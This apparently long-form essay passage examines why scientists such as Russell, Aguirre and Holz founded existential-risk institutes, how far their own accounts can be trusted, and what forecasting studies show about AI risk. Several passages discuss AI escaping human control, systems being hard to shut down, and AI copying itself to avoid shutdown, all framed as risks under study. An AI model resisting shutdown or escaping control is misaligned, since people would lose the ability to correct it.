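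Experts can also be badly wrong about their own subject. Russell's favourite example is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell writes that the problem went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than a day. That overstates it, because Szilard did not yet know which element would sustain such a reaction, and chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium only in December 1938. The story is a good reason to distrust an expert who calls something impossible, but it doesn't show that outsiders predict better, because Szilard was a physicist too.

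Russell has a better reply, which is that AI researchers had been trying to build machines as intelligent as people since 1956, and some of them were now reassuring the public that they would never succeed. He compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff as fast as he can and promises the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. Experts who say that AI will never match people need to give a reason beyond their own expertise.

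Not all AI specialists dismissed Hawking. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that people would stay in charge "for a decently long time", but he also expected full AI within a few decades and admitted that it might conceivably destroy us. The computer scientist David Dowe, writing in The Conversation, could imagine computers getting out of control through ordinary faults, without consciously taking over, and thought that some might be hard to turn off. Edge's *Book excerpt* (2016) describes a collection of essays on thinking machines by nearly 200 scientists, artists and other writers. Few were as pessimistic as Hawking, though most thought people should be working out how to live with such machines. In 2015 Russell gave a public lecture for CSER on whether the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates deserved concern. Krakovna's *Stuart Russell on the long-term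 future of AI* (2015) summarised the lecture for FLI.

A famous person's signature attracts attention, as Tallinn had hoped when he helped to start CSER. How much it should change a reader's mind depends on how likely that person was to sign even if the danger was not real. Hawking had been saying similar things since 2001. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that he would sign if the danger was real and a 70 per cent chance if it was not. A reader who had put the danger at 10 per cent should then raise that estimate to only about 11 per cent.

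Russell had more to lose. He wrote that the article publicly committed him to the view that his own field might endanger humanity. If he had a 50 per cent chance of signing when the danger was real and a 10 per cent chance when it was not, the same reader should raise the probability of real danger from 10 per cent to about 36. These figures are only illustrations, and the four signatures shouldn't be multiplied together as if they were independent, because Tegmark knew the other three and all four signed the same text.

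Later readers valued Russell's support for the same reason. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, called Russell's *Human Compatible* a "crystallized proof" that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. The reviewer thought it showed this better than Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, because Bostrom was a philosopher. Judea Pearl, one of the most distinguished AI researchers, wrote that Russell's book had made him "a convert" and that Russell was a leading authority on AI, "unlike outside alarmists and futurists".

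## Anthony Aguirre, Daniel Holz and Stephen Cave: shorter accounts

Three other founders have said much less than Tallinn or Price about why they took up existential risk. Anthony Aguirre and Daniel Holz have mentioned their reasons in passing, mostly in interviews about other topics, and Stephen Cave's reasons are harder to find.

### Anthony Aguirre

Aguirre is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He has worked on black holes, the foundations of quantum mechanics and the first moments of the universe, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Anthony Aguirre*. He and Tegmark already ran FQXi when, over dinner in January 2014, Tegmark talked him into co-founding FLI.

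Aguirre told Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that he, Tegmark and "a few others" had started to think about the long-term future and the technologies that might transform it, and then set up a nonprofit to steer those technologies in a better direction. He named no book, argument or event that prompted this. At the time, AI was only beginning to work, and machines with general intelligence seemed decades away or, to some people, centuries away. He remembered the subject as "pleasantly abstract".

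Aguirre therefore seems to have acted before he thought the danger was urgent. He was speaking about ten years later, and AI's advances since 2014 may have led him to exaggerate how calm he had been. But FLI's launch in May 2014 covered much besides AI, which suggests its founders did not yet see AI as an emergency.

At about the same time, Aguirre started Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He thought that anyone who wanted to steer the future should know what different choices were likely to lead to. He told Filan that Metaculus had helped FLI "surprisingly little", because it hardly ever matters whether something is 70 or 80 per cent likely. He found it more useful to turn a vague worry into a question with a definite answer.

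This makes sense for most decisions. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is 70 or 80 per cent, but not when it is 1 per cent. Aguirre agreed that the difference between 1 and 10 per cent is huge, and he thinks a few people left Ukraine before the war because Metaculus rated an invasion more likely than most people did.

Aguirre's main argument about AI now concerns control. He asked Filan to imagine ten kindergarten children who bring in a chief executive to solve their problems. The executive knows more than they do and is far more persuasive, so the children can't control what happens next. People might be in the same position with a superintelligence. Aguirre doesn't claim to know that the control problem is unsolvable, but nobody has shown that it can be solved even in principle. He therefore wants something close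 to a proof of safety before anyone builds such a machine.

Company directors sometimes dismiss a chief executive who knows the business much better than they do. They can do so because banks, courts and security guards will act on their decision. The children have no such backing, and people would lose theirs if AI systems came to run the banks and courts. Aguirre also told Filan that people could lose control without any single machine taking over, by leaving more and more decisions to a network of AI systems. The comparison is less useful for judging whether people would come to harm, since small children often do well in the care of adults they can't control.

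*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) turns this worry into a proposal. Companies are openly trying to build AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people. Aguirre thinks they may succeed within years, and he expects such systems to replace people almost inevitably. He asks governments to close the "gates" to them and to encourage AI that remains a tool, for uses such as medicine and research. He would accept reversing this decision if there were first strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion.

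The line between a tool and an autonomous system is hard to maintain, as Tallinn argued to Karnofsky in 2011, because somebody can always let a tool act on its own answers. Aguirre would have to rely on the law to prevent this. He told Filan that the most advanced systems should need a licence, with independent checks that are stricter for more powerful systems. He pointed out that aircraft, cars and drugs already have to pass such checks.

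He also argues that humanity has set limits before, on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. These precedents are encouraging but imperfect. Few of the banned activities looked as profitable as AI does, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons expired less than a year after the essay came out.

Aguirre overstates the agreement among AI developers. He writes that there is no controversy about the risk among the people building advanced AI, because the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a statement that AI could cause extinction. But Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, puts the chance of doom below 0.1 per cent, according to the podcast host Liron Shapira.

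Aguirre posted the first version of his essay *Keep the Future Human* in November 2023, eight months after FLI called for a pause in AI development. In a closing note, he says he wrote it because he feels that, as a scientist, he should tell "the unvarnished truth". This does not explain how he came to believe that the danger was real.

Aguirre is now FLI's chief executive, and control remains his main theme. In a later essay, "Control Inversion", announced on Keep the Future Human's *We must not build AI to replace humans*, he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb their makers' power instead of adding to it. In September 2026 he warned in Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* that machines could end up running civilisation. His methods have also become more confrontational, and since the 2023 letter FLI has more often opposed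 what AI companies want. He recalled to Filan that FLI could once get the heads of AI labs into one room, "smiling and agreeing with each other", whereas some of them are now bitter rivals.

### Daniel Holz and the Doomsday Clock

Holz came to existential risk mainly through nuclear weapons. He chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying its own civilisation, with midnight representing catastrophe. Einstein, Oppenheimer and Manhattan Project scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 to warn the public about the new weapons, and the Bulletin introduced the Clock two years later. About 20 experts meet at least once a year to assess whether the danger has grown or shrunk since the last setting.

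CBS News' *"Doomsday Clock" moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) and Shapira both go through its history, which includes these settings:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First setting |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial test ban treaty |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and the START treaty |
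| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate risk, made worse by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Russia's war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Too little progress on known dangers |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Arms race, expiring treaty, climate change, AI |

In More To The Story's *Is AI Pushing Us Closer to Nuclear Disaster?* (2025), Holz said he first came across the Clock in *Watchmen*, a comic from the 1980s. He also said he was "genuinely terrified" of nuclear war, and that it scared him that most other people were not. He used to ask his lecture audiences who worried about it. Only people who had lived through the Cuban missile crisis raised their hands, he recalled in University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?*

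Holz's work with the Bulletin shaped a course, also called "Are We Doomed?", that he planned with the sociologist James Evans before Covid-19 and first taught in spring 2021. Its main threats were nuclear war, climate change and disinformation, and Holz described AI and pandemics as "waiting in the wings". Three years later, the syllabus, *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024), still began with the Doomsday Clock and nuclear annihilation, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, also came to lecture on AI.

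Holz told Galchen, who wrote about the course for *The New Yorker*, that he started it because he wanted to do something "that felt relevant". He had fallen into "a postpartum depression of sorts" after a series of breakthroughs on black holes and gravitational waves. He told Shapira that he founded XLab because students came to him wanting to learn about these dangers and make a difference, and he had "nothing to offer them", since the Bulletin was not a research organisation.

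The two stories fit together. The low mood led to the course, and the idea for the laboratory came out of the course, according to the notes for *Existential Risk* (2025), a podcast interview with Holz. XLab's summer programme began in 2022, and the university's magazine still described the laboratory as being planned in 2023, so the teaching came first. But neither story explains why Holz thought the dangers were real. He was already working with the Bulletin by then, and he doesn't say in these interviews why he started.

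He does give a general reason why people like him take an interest, telling Physics Today that physicists have a moral responsibility to deal with the catastrophic risks their science creates. He also thinks cosmologists may see humanity's fragility more clearly because they know how big and old the universe is. Rees and Tegmark fit this description, but most cosmologists have not founded such an institute.

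### How the dangers combine

Holz dislikes having to choose between nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. He told Shapira that nuclear war is the easiest way to picture the end of civilisation, because it could happen within the hour. But he asked whether it would count as a nuclear disaster or an AI disaster if an AI system in a nuclear command centre launched the missiles by mistake. Climate change could also drive millions of people from their homes and start a war. He told *Physics Today* that AI risk is generally "AI plus something else".

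He is trying to write a "doomsday equation", and says that even mild interactions between dangers change the result radically. For example, if four independent dangers each have a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation this century, the chance that at least one does so is about 19 per cent. If each danger makes each of the others 50 per cent more likely, the individual chances rise to about 17 per cent and the combined chance to roughly 52 per cent. But somebody has to estimate the size of each interaction from little evidence, so the equation would still rely on guesses, though it would show where they are.

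Nobody currently uses an equation to set the Clock. Holz says that the board decides by informed discussion and consensus, and that the Clock is not a prediction. A move from 89 seconds to 85 therefore can't be converted into a change in probability.

### The 2026 setting

On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) blames a failure of leadership in Russia, China, the United States and other countries. It describes a nuclear arms race and three conflicts involving nuclear powers. It also warns about mirror life, synthetic cells built from mirror-image molecules, which might escape the normal controls on growth and spread through every ecosystem.

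Holz put most weight on New START, the American-Russian treaty due to expire on 5 February. He said in UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) that without it there would be "nothing preventing a runaway nuclear arms race". He told CBS News that he was also worried about worsening droughts and floods, an AI arms race and the rise of nationalistic autocracies. The treaty expired, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) page still showed the clock at 85 seconds to midnight.

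Holz told Shapira that this was the most dangerous moment in the Clock's history, a bold claim given that the history includes the Cuban missile crisis. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout that crisis, which ended before the board could react, so comparing the settings doesn't show which moment was more dangerous.

His own probabilities don't fit the claim well either. He put the chance that civilisation will end within about a century at 30 or 40 per cent, perhaps up to 50. By the end of civilisation he meant a world where some people survive but have no electricity or functioning governments, much like the disaster behind Rees's fifty-fifty estimate. But he also thought humanity had less than an even chance of getting through the Cold War. If the danger stayed at that level, the chance of getting through a century would be about one in five. Holz may expect the danger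 to fall, and he did say he has hope, but more likely he gave rough answers to separate questions and did not check them against each other.

### Holz on AI

AI became a major worry for Holz later than nuclear war did. When Shapira asked him in early 2026 how likely it was that people would lose control of a superintelligent machine by 2050, he said 10 or 20 per cent, with large uncertainties. He added that he would probably have given a different number five years earlier. He had read some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's work and found many of the arguments compelling, though he said he knew less about this subject than about others.

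He seems to have been most impressed that some of the predictions are coming true. He said that people had worked out in advance how AI systems might misbehave, and that early signs of that behaviour are now appearing. This is better evidence than an argument alone, because the predictions could have failed. It supports the forecasters' warnings about early misbehaviour more than their warnings about extinction, which nobody can test in the same way. Holz made a similar distinction. Shapira later described his figure as the chance of AI killing everyone, but Holz had said he was "more fuzzy" about what would follow a loss of control.

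The Bulletin has been more cautious in public. In February 2024 its chief executive, Rachel Bronson, said of AI, "we're not yet convinced that it's existential". The 2026 statement covers AI in armies, AI-designed pathogens and disinformation, but not a machine that escapes human control. Holz told Shapira that the board does discuss that danger, but conceded, "We may not explicitly list it."

In 2025 he worried most about AI in nuclear command systems. Governments promise to keep a person in charge, but that person's information may come entirely from AI. After a warning, an American president would have seven to nine minutes to decide whether to launch, which leaves little time to check the warning.

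Holz would welcome a pause in AI development but wouldn't rely on one alone. He also wants regulation and more safety research in case development continues. XLab's students are trying to reproduce published results in AI safety, and some of their attempts have failed. Other students are using AI to map the world's AI data centres, though Holz points out that such a map could also serve as a list of military targets.

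### Stephen Cave and the origin of CFI

Stephen Cave is a philosopher who has helped lead CFI since it opened in 2016. He earned a doctorate at Cambridge, then spent nearly a decade as a policy adviser and diplomat at the British Foreign Office before returning to writing and academia, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Stephen Cave*. There is no known first-person account of what drew him to AI, and the reason can't be inferred from his career.

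CFI grew out of CSER, and Price, who helped found both, was the main link between them. But CFI also had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and the long-term funding that CSER lacked when it began.

CFI studies only AI, whereas CSER also covers pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. But CFI asks much broader questions about AI. When Armstrong (2017) interviewed Cave in *AI*, the centre's stated purpose was to help people take the opportunities of AI while avoiding the risks. The topics included what intelligence is, who is to blame when an AI kills someone, and whether robots should have rights. A person could work on any of these without believing that AI might end humanity.

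The wider subject fits Price's expectation that AI would turn out either very well or very badly, but it is less clear whether the founders chose it for that reason. Cave's own work is broad. He has co-edited *AI Narratives*, *Imagining AI* and *Feminist AI*, and most of his research is on the philosophy and ethics of technology. As of 2026, he is CFI's academic director and co-directs Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

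### Whether these founders took a different route

Holz, like Rees, is an astrophysicist who first feared nuclear war, admired the scientists who had warned about it, and later became more concerned about AI. The main difference is that Holz could join an organisation those scientists had founded, and he started his own only when students wanted something it did not offer.

A friend recruited Aguirre while the subject still seemed abstract, and he now talks about AI with an urgency that he says he did not feel in 2014. Much of his alarm seems to have come after the institute was founded, as AI improved, whereas Tallinn and Price describe an argument or a conversation that came before an institute. Cave may have been persuaded before or after he joined an institute, or he may just have taken a job that interested him.

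## How far the founders' accounts show causes

Huw Price remembers sharing a taxi with Jaan Tallinn, what Tallinn told him and how much it intrigued him. Price also believes he took the danger from AI seriously because of Tallinn's long career in software. People usually remember an event like the taxi ride fairly well, but they may be much worse at knowing which part of it changed their minds.

### What people know about their own reasons

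Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people give whichever explanation seems most plausible, much as a stranger would, although it feels to them like introspection.

In the best-known experiment, by Nisbett and Wilson, interviewers in a shop showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings side by side and asked which was the best quality. The passers-by thought they were taking part in a consumer survey. All four pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it mattered when the interviewers asked.

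Nisbett and Nancy Bellows also ran an experiment in which women read a long file on a job applicant. They varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant was good-looking or had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers then judged her and said how much each detail had affected their judgments. Their reports about how they judged her intelligence were very accurate. The correlation with the real effects was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. Their reports about why they liked her did not match the real effects (the correlation was −0.31). In both cases, outsiders who had not seen the file guessed the effects about as well as the readers did. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

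Price's explanation does not clearly pass this test. Anyone might guess that a practical man's worry would impress a philosopher, so Price may have guessed it about himself. But no outsider would have guessed that Tallinn wrote a program to collect Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts. Nisbett and Wilson did not dispute memories of that kind, since they accepted that people know a great deal about their own past, their feelings and plans, and what they were paying attention to.

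People can also forget that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own views. Those who felt they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, whereas a control group remembered their old opinions correctly. Max Tegmark's recollection that he has worried about powerful technology since he was fourteen may contain some of this error. Anthony Aguirre's memory of 2014 is more convincing in this respect, because he recalls being much calmer then than he is now, and the same error would have made him remember being alarmed.

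Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to become less accurate with time, as people forget the real influences and fall back on standard explanations. Price wrote his essay roughly a year and a half after the taxi ride. Aguirre was looking back about ten years, and Martin Rees described his fears during the Cuban missile crisis more than forty years after it happened.

The stocking experiment is a poor model for a founder's decision in one way, because the four pairs were identical and only something trivial could tip a shopper's choice. Someone who spends years on a problem has usually had real reasons to consider. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that position may have been only one of several causes, and that some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly.

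### The reply from Ericsson and Simon

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, blamed many of the errors on the questions, though they did not dispute these results. They argued that people can report what they are paying attention to while they think, and often immediately afterwards. People go wrong when asked about something they never noticed, because they have to work out an answer. In one card-sorting experiment they cite, people said where they would put each card before placing it, and did as they had said on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

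Some of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review were impossible to answer from memory. One experimenter asked a man why he had taken more electric shocks than average, but the man had no memory of comparing himself with anybody. Other experimenters asked people how they would have reacted in different conditions. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that people can't remember reactions they never had.

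If the taxi ride made the difference, Price would not have helped to found CSER without it. He can remember the ride and what he did next, but not what he would have done otherwise. His account alone therefore can't establish that the ride made the difference, even if it is honest and exact.

Ericsson and Simon gave more weight to specific reports than to general ones. Someone who says only that they solved a problem in stages may be guessing, but a person who immediately names stages that fit the problem probably remembers them. Tallinn gives this kind of detail, including which essay he came across, which argument impressed him most and how long he met with Yudkowsky. Daniel Holz's remark that physicists have a moral responsibility for the risks their science creates is much more general, and many physicists who have not founded institutes would agree with it.

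They also quoted the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a report of someone's thinking is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A book or friend missing from a founder's story may therefore still have mattered. Tegmark leaves his 2005 paper with Nick Bostrom out of the story of how he founded FLI, but that does not show the paper had no effect on him.

More recent research gives more support to people's accounts of their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to choose between options, such as homes to rent, that differed in several ways, and then to say how they had chosen. They compared the answers with computer models of people's actual choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but many people were highly accurate, and they did better than a group of decision scientists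 had predicted. Founders, however, make the decision to start an institute once and usually explain it years later, so there is no series of choices to check their explanations against.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that the stocking experiment doesn't discredit introspection, because critics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of the decision. On this view, the shoppers may have known how they decided without knowing what influenced them. The distinction is useful, but it does little to support the founders' accounts, because a claim about what persuaded someone is a claim about causes.

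### Which parts of the accounts hold up

The founders' accounts are most reliable about their meetings and reading. Founders experienced these directly, and other people sometimes left a record too. A physicist's blog places Tallinn at the Copenhagen conference, and an email shows what Tallinn thought before he met Yudkowsky. Dates are less reliable, though they are easy to correct when documents survive. Tegmark has put his New Year's resolution in two different years, and Bostrom cannot remember which donors' dinner was which.

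A founder's memory of what he thought at the time deserves some trust, especially if he reported it early. Price said as early as November 2012 that Tallinn's worry had intrigued him, so he very probably was intrigued during the taxi ride or soon afterwards. It is harder to know whether he would have acted without that interest.

The founders' explanations of why an argument persuaded them are the weakest part of their accounts, though some are weaker than others. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to identify a cause correctly when it is obvious and there are few other plausible causes. Tallinn read for a year before the email in which he agreed with Yudkowsky, and the first cheque followed the meeting. His wealth and free time help to explain why he acted, but they hardly explain why he chose a subject that almost nobody took seriously. Price's case has more possible causes, because he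 already knew I. J. Good's argument, was about to move to Cambridge and knew Rees. He also liked Tallinn's commitment and background, and he may not be able to tell how much each of these influenced him.

### People who heard the case and were not moved

The founders were all willing to start or lead an institute, so their stories can't show how often the same arguments fail. Tallinn's talks with about a thousand billionaires give a rough idea of the failure rate. If ten of them had taken up the cause, each might now sincerely credit a powerful argument, even though it had failed 99 per cent of the time. However, a billionaire can believe in a danger without paying to reduce it, so Tallinn's count is better evidence of how many acted than of how many were convinced.

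The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supported both CSER and CFI although, according to Price, she did not expect general AI any time soon. She evidently saw value in the centres without accepting the claim that worried Tallinn most. Her concern about AI's limitations is a good reason to support research on AI even if superintelligence never comes.

Others came to CSER because of different dangers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its executive director at the time, told Sergay that the economist Partha Dasgupta and the conservation scientist Bill Sutherland guided its work on species loss. He repeated the biologist Paul Ehrlich's comparison of species loss to removing rivets from an aeroplane, where nobody knows which one will make a wing fall off. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted to sleepless nights, but when he listed the threats, he began with nuclear war, climate change and species loss. He thought the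 AI of that time could not cause a catastrophe, though it might be very different in 20 to 50 years. Being listed as a CSER adviser is therefore weak evidence that someone accepted the argument about AI.

Sabine Hossenfelder is the closest comparison to Price, because she is a physicist who heard Tallinn's warning at the same conference and rejected it. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI, sorts the premises behind such disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Of Hossenfelder's reasons, her doubt that AI was close is factual, her trust that intelligent machines would value life is causal, and her indifference to a painless replacement of humans is moral.

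Any one of these reasons would be enough to leave her unworried. If half of an audience agreed with Tallinn on each of the three points, independently of the other two, only one listener in eight would agree with him on all three. A speaker can therefore make a good case for every point and still persuade very few people.

Some people who were unmoved at first changed their position later. Holden Karnofsky remained critical after questioning Tallinn on a call in 2011, but he later helped lead Open Philanthropy, which became a major donor to FHI. Dario Amodei had doubts on the same call and later co-founded an AI company, partly because of concerns about safety. But Steven Pinker debated with Rees for years and never accepted his pessimism about bioterrorism. These cases show that hearing the argument is not enough to persuade someone, though one conversation can't show whether they will ever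 be persuaded.

### Friends, money and seniority

Another explanation is that the founders knew each other. Price, Tegmark and Aguirre helped organise the 2011 conference, and Tallinn took part in it. By mid-2014 these four had helped found CSER and FLI. Tegmark had also written papers with Bostrom, Rees and Aguirre by 2006. These friendships spread the arguments and made it easier to find a partner, so the institutes are not independent evidence that the danger is real.

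Knowing the right people was not enough either. About 130 scientists joined the voyage that opened the 2011 conference, but the five institutes had only ten founders and first directors in total, so at least 120 of those scientists founded none of them. Bostrom and Rees had also published their warnings by 2003, earlier than the first record of most of these ties.

People tend to overlook how others influence them. The psychologists Latané and Darley, whose work Nisbett and Wilson discuss, found that the more people overhear what sounds like a seizure in another room, the less likely each one is to help. Participants insisted that the presence of others had made no difference, however the experimenters asked the question. A founder who doesn't mention his friends may therefore still have been persuaded by them. Price and Tallinn are unusually open about this influence. Each credits the other,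 and Tallinn admits using his reputation to get the argument heard.

A shared outlook may also have mattered. S. J. Beard and Rachel Bronson see a belief in powerful but safe technology behind many of the institutes. This fits Bostrom well, but it fits Rees and Holz less well, since both started from the fear of nuclear war. Beard and Bronson are also insiders, as Beard works at CSER and Bronson ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. An outsider might give less weight to the field's ideas and more to its funding.

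Money helps explain when the institutes opened. Bostrom had written about existential risk for several years before James Martin paid for FHI, and Tallinn provided seed funding for both CSER and FLI. Money explains the founders' beliefs less well, because Bostrom and Rees had published theirs before they had any institute to fund. Once an institute exists, however, its staff have a financial reason to keep believing in the danger they are paid to study. This applies least to Rees, Price and Tegmark, who had secure university posts, and to Tallinn, who was giving away his own money.

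Funding can also affect how founders tell their stories. Sergay interviewed Rees and Price for a series published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which was paying for part of CSER's research. Rees and Price therefore had some reason to make the work sound important. But both were cautious in what they said about AI in those interviews, so neither seems to have exaggerated the danger to please a funder.

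Seniority made it easier for the founders to speak up. Rees was about 70 and Astronomer Royal when he helped to found CSER, so a reputation for odd opinions could hardly hurt his career. Tegmark made much the same point in his remark about using his tenure. If junior researchers had the same worries but kept quiet, the founders were the people who could voice them with little risk to their careers.

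Seniority explains why some founders could make the subject more respectable, but it is a weaker explanation for why they believed in the danger. Bostrom was only 32 when FHI opened, Viktoriya Krakovna was still a graduate student when she co-founded FLI, and Yudkowsky, who influenced Tallinn most, had no university post.

The founders would agree with much of this. Price and Tallinn wanted Cambridge's name because they thought academics avoided the subject for fear of embarrassment. The founders could also reply that these explanations don't address whether the argument is sound. A danger can be real even if someone heard about it from a friend and was senior enough to take time to investigate it.

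### Measuring opinion before and after

Researchers can avoid many problems of memory by asking people for their opinions before they hear an argument. Kestin and Soares (2026) did this at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put objections to him for about 35 minutes before taking questions from the audience.

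Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and afterwards. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by six percentage points. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change because the survey offered only seven broad ranges. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

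Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. One evening's argument can evidently persuade people who have not thought much about a subject. But these people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The survey also ended that evening, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

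Tallinn was a newcomer of this kind when he found Yudkowsky's essay, but Price was not when he met Tallinn.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers people who were less new to the subject. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were experts on the subject. The worried group were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls.

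| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outdoes people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of very severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

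The worried group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. Each median moved by about a fifth of its starting value, and many participants did not credit their change to arguments they heard during the project. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they converged so little.

The sceptics and the worried group agreed that very capable AI was likely this century but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried group were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Tallinn, who thinks people should judge a precise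 argument as they would a computer program, resembles them in this. Perhaps the founders already trusted long chains of reasoning, and the same reasoning did not persuade others.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested a less flattering explanation, that the worried experts have more to lose by changing their minds because, if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history. On this view, a superforecaster would lose little by moving from one in a thousand to 2 or 3 per cent. The motive is plausible, but it does not explain why the sceptics' median barely moved while the worried group's fell by five percentage points.

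The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory, for example if an evaluator found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. That can be sensible, because well-informed peers may have noticed something new, but it is also how an opinion spreads through a group of friends. No question that would be settled by 2030 seemed likely to end the disagreement, and one of the best would narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5 per cent on average.

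Researchers in other fields also report mixed results when they work with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had run joint studies with people they disagreed with. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory. These are again self-reports, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

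Even the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, or about one in 830, and many of them thought their own estimates worryingly high. A sceptic could therefore accept Rees's case for a small research centre without becoming any more worried.

Later results have tested the forecasters' accuracy more than the arguments in the debate. In 2022, before the debate, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening so soon, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three on other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results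 an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

The superforecasters therefore underestimated how fast AI would progress, which ought to worry anyone who relies on their assumption that the world changes slowly. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, and both were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. So the early results do not yet show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

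The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a separate panel that the institute questioned between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question was about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2100 if AI makes rapid progress by 2030, and 2 per cent if progress is slow. Superforecasters' median chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster, killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by 2050, was 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent among experts. The panel and the questions differed from those of 2023, so these figures cannot show whether the 11 sceptics have since changed their minds.
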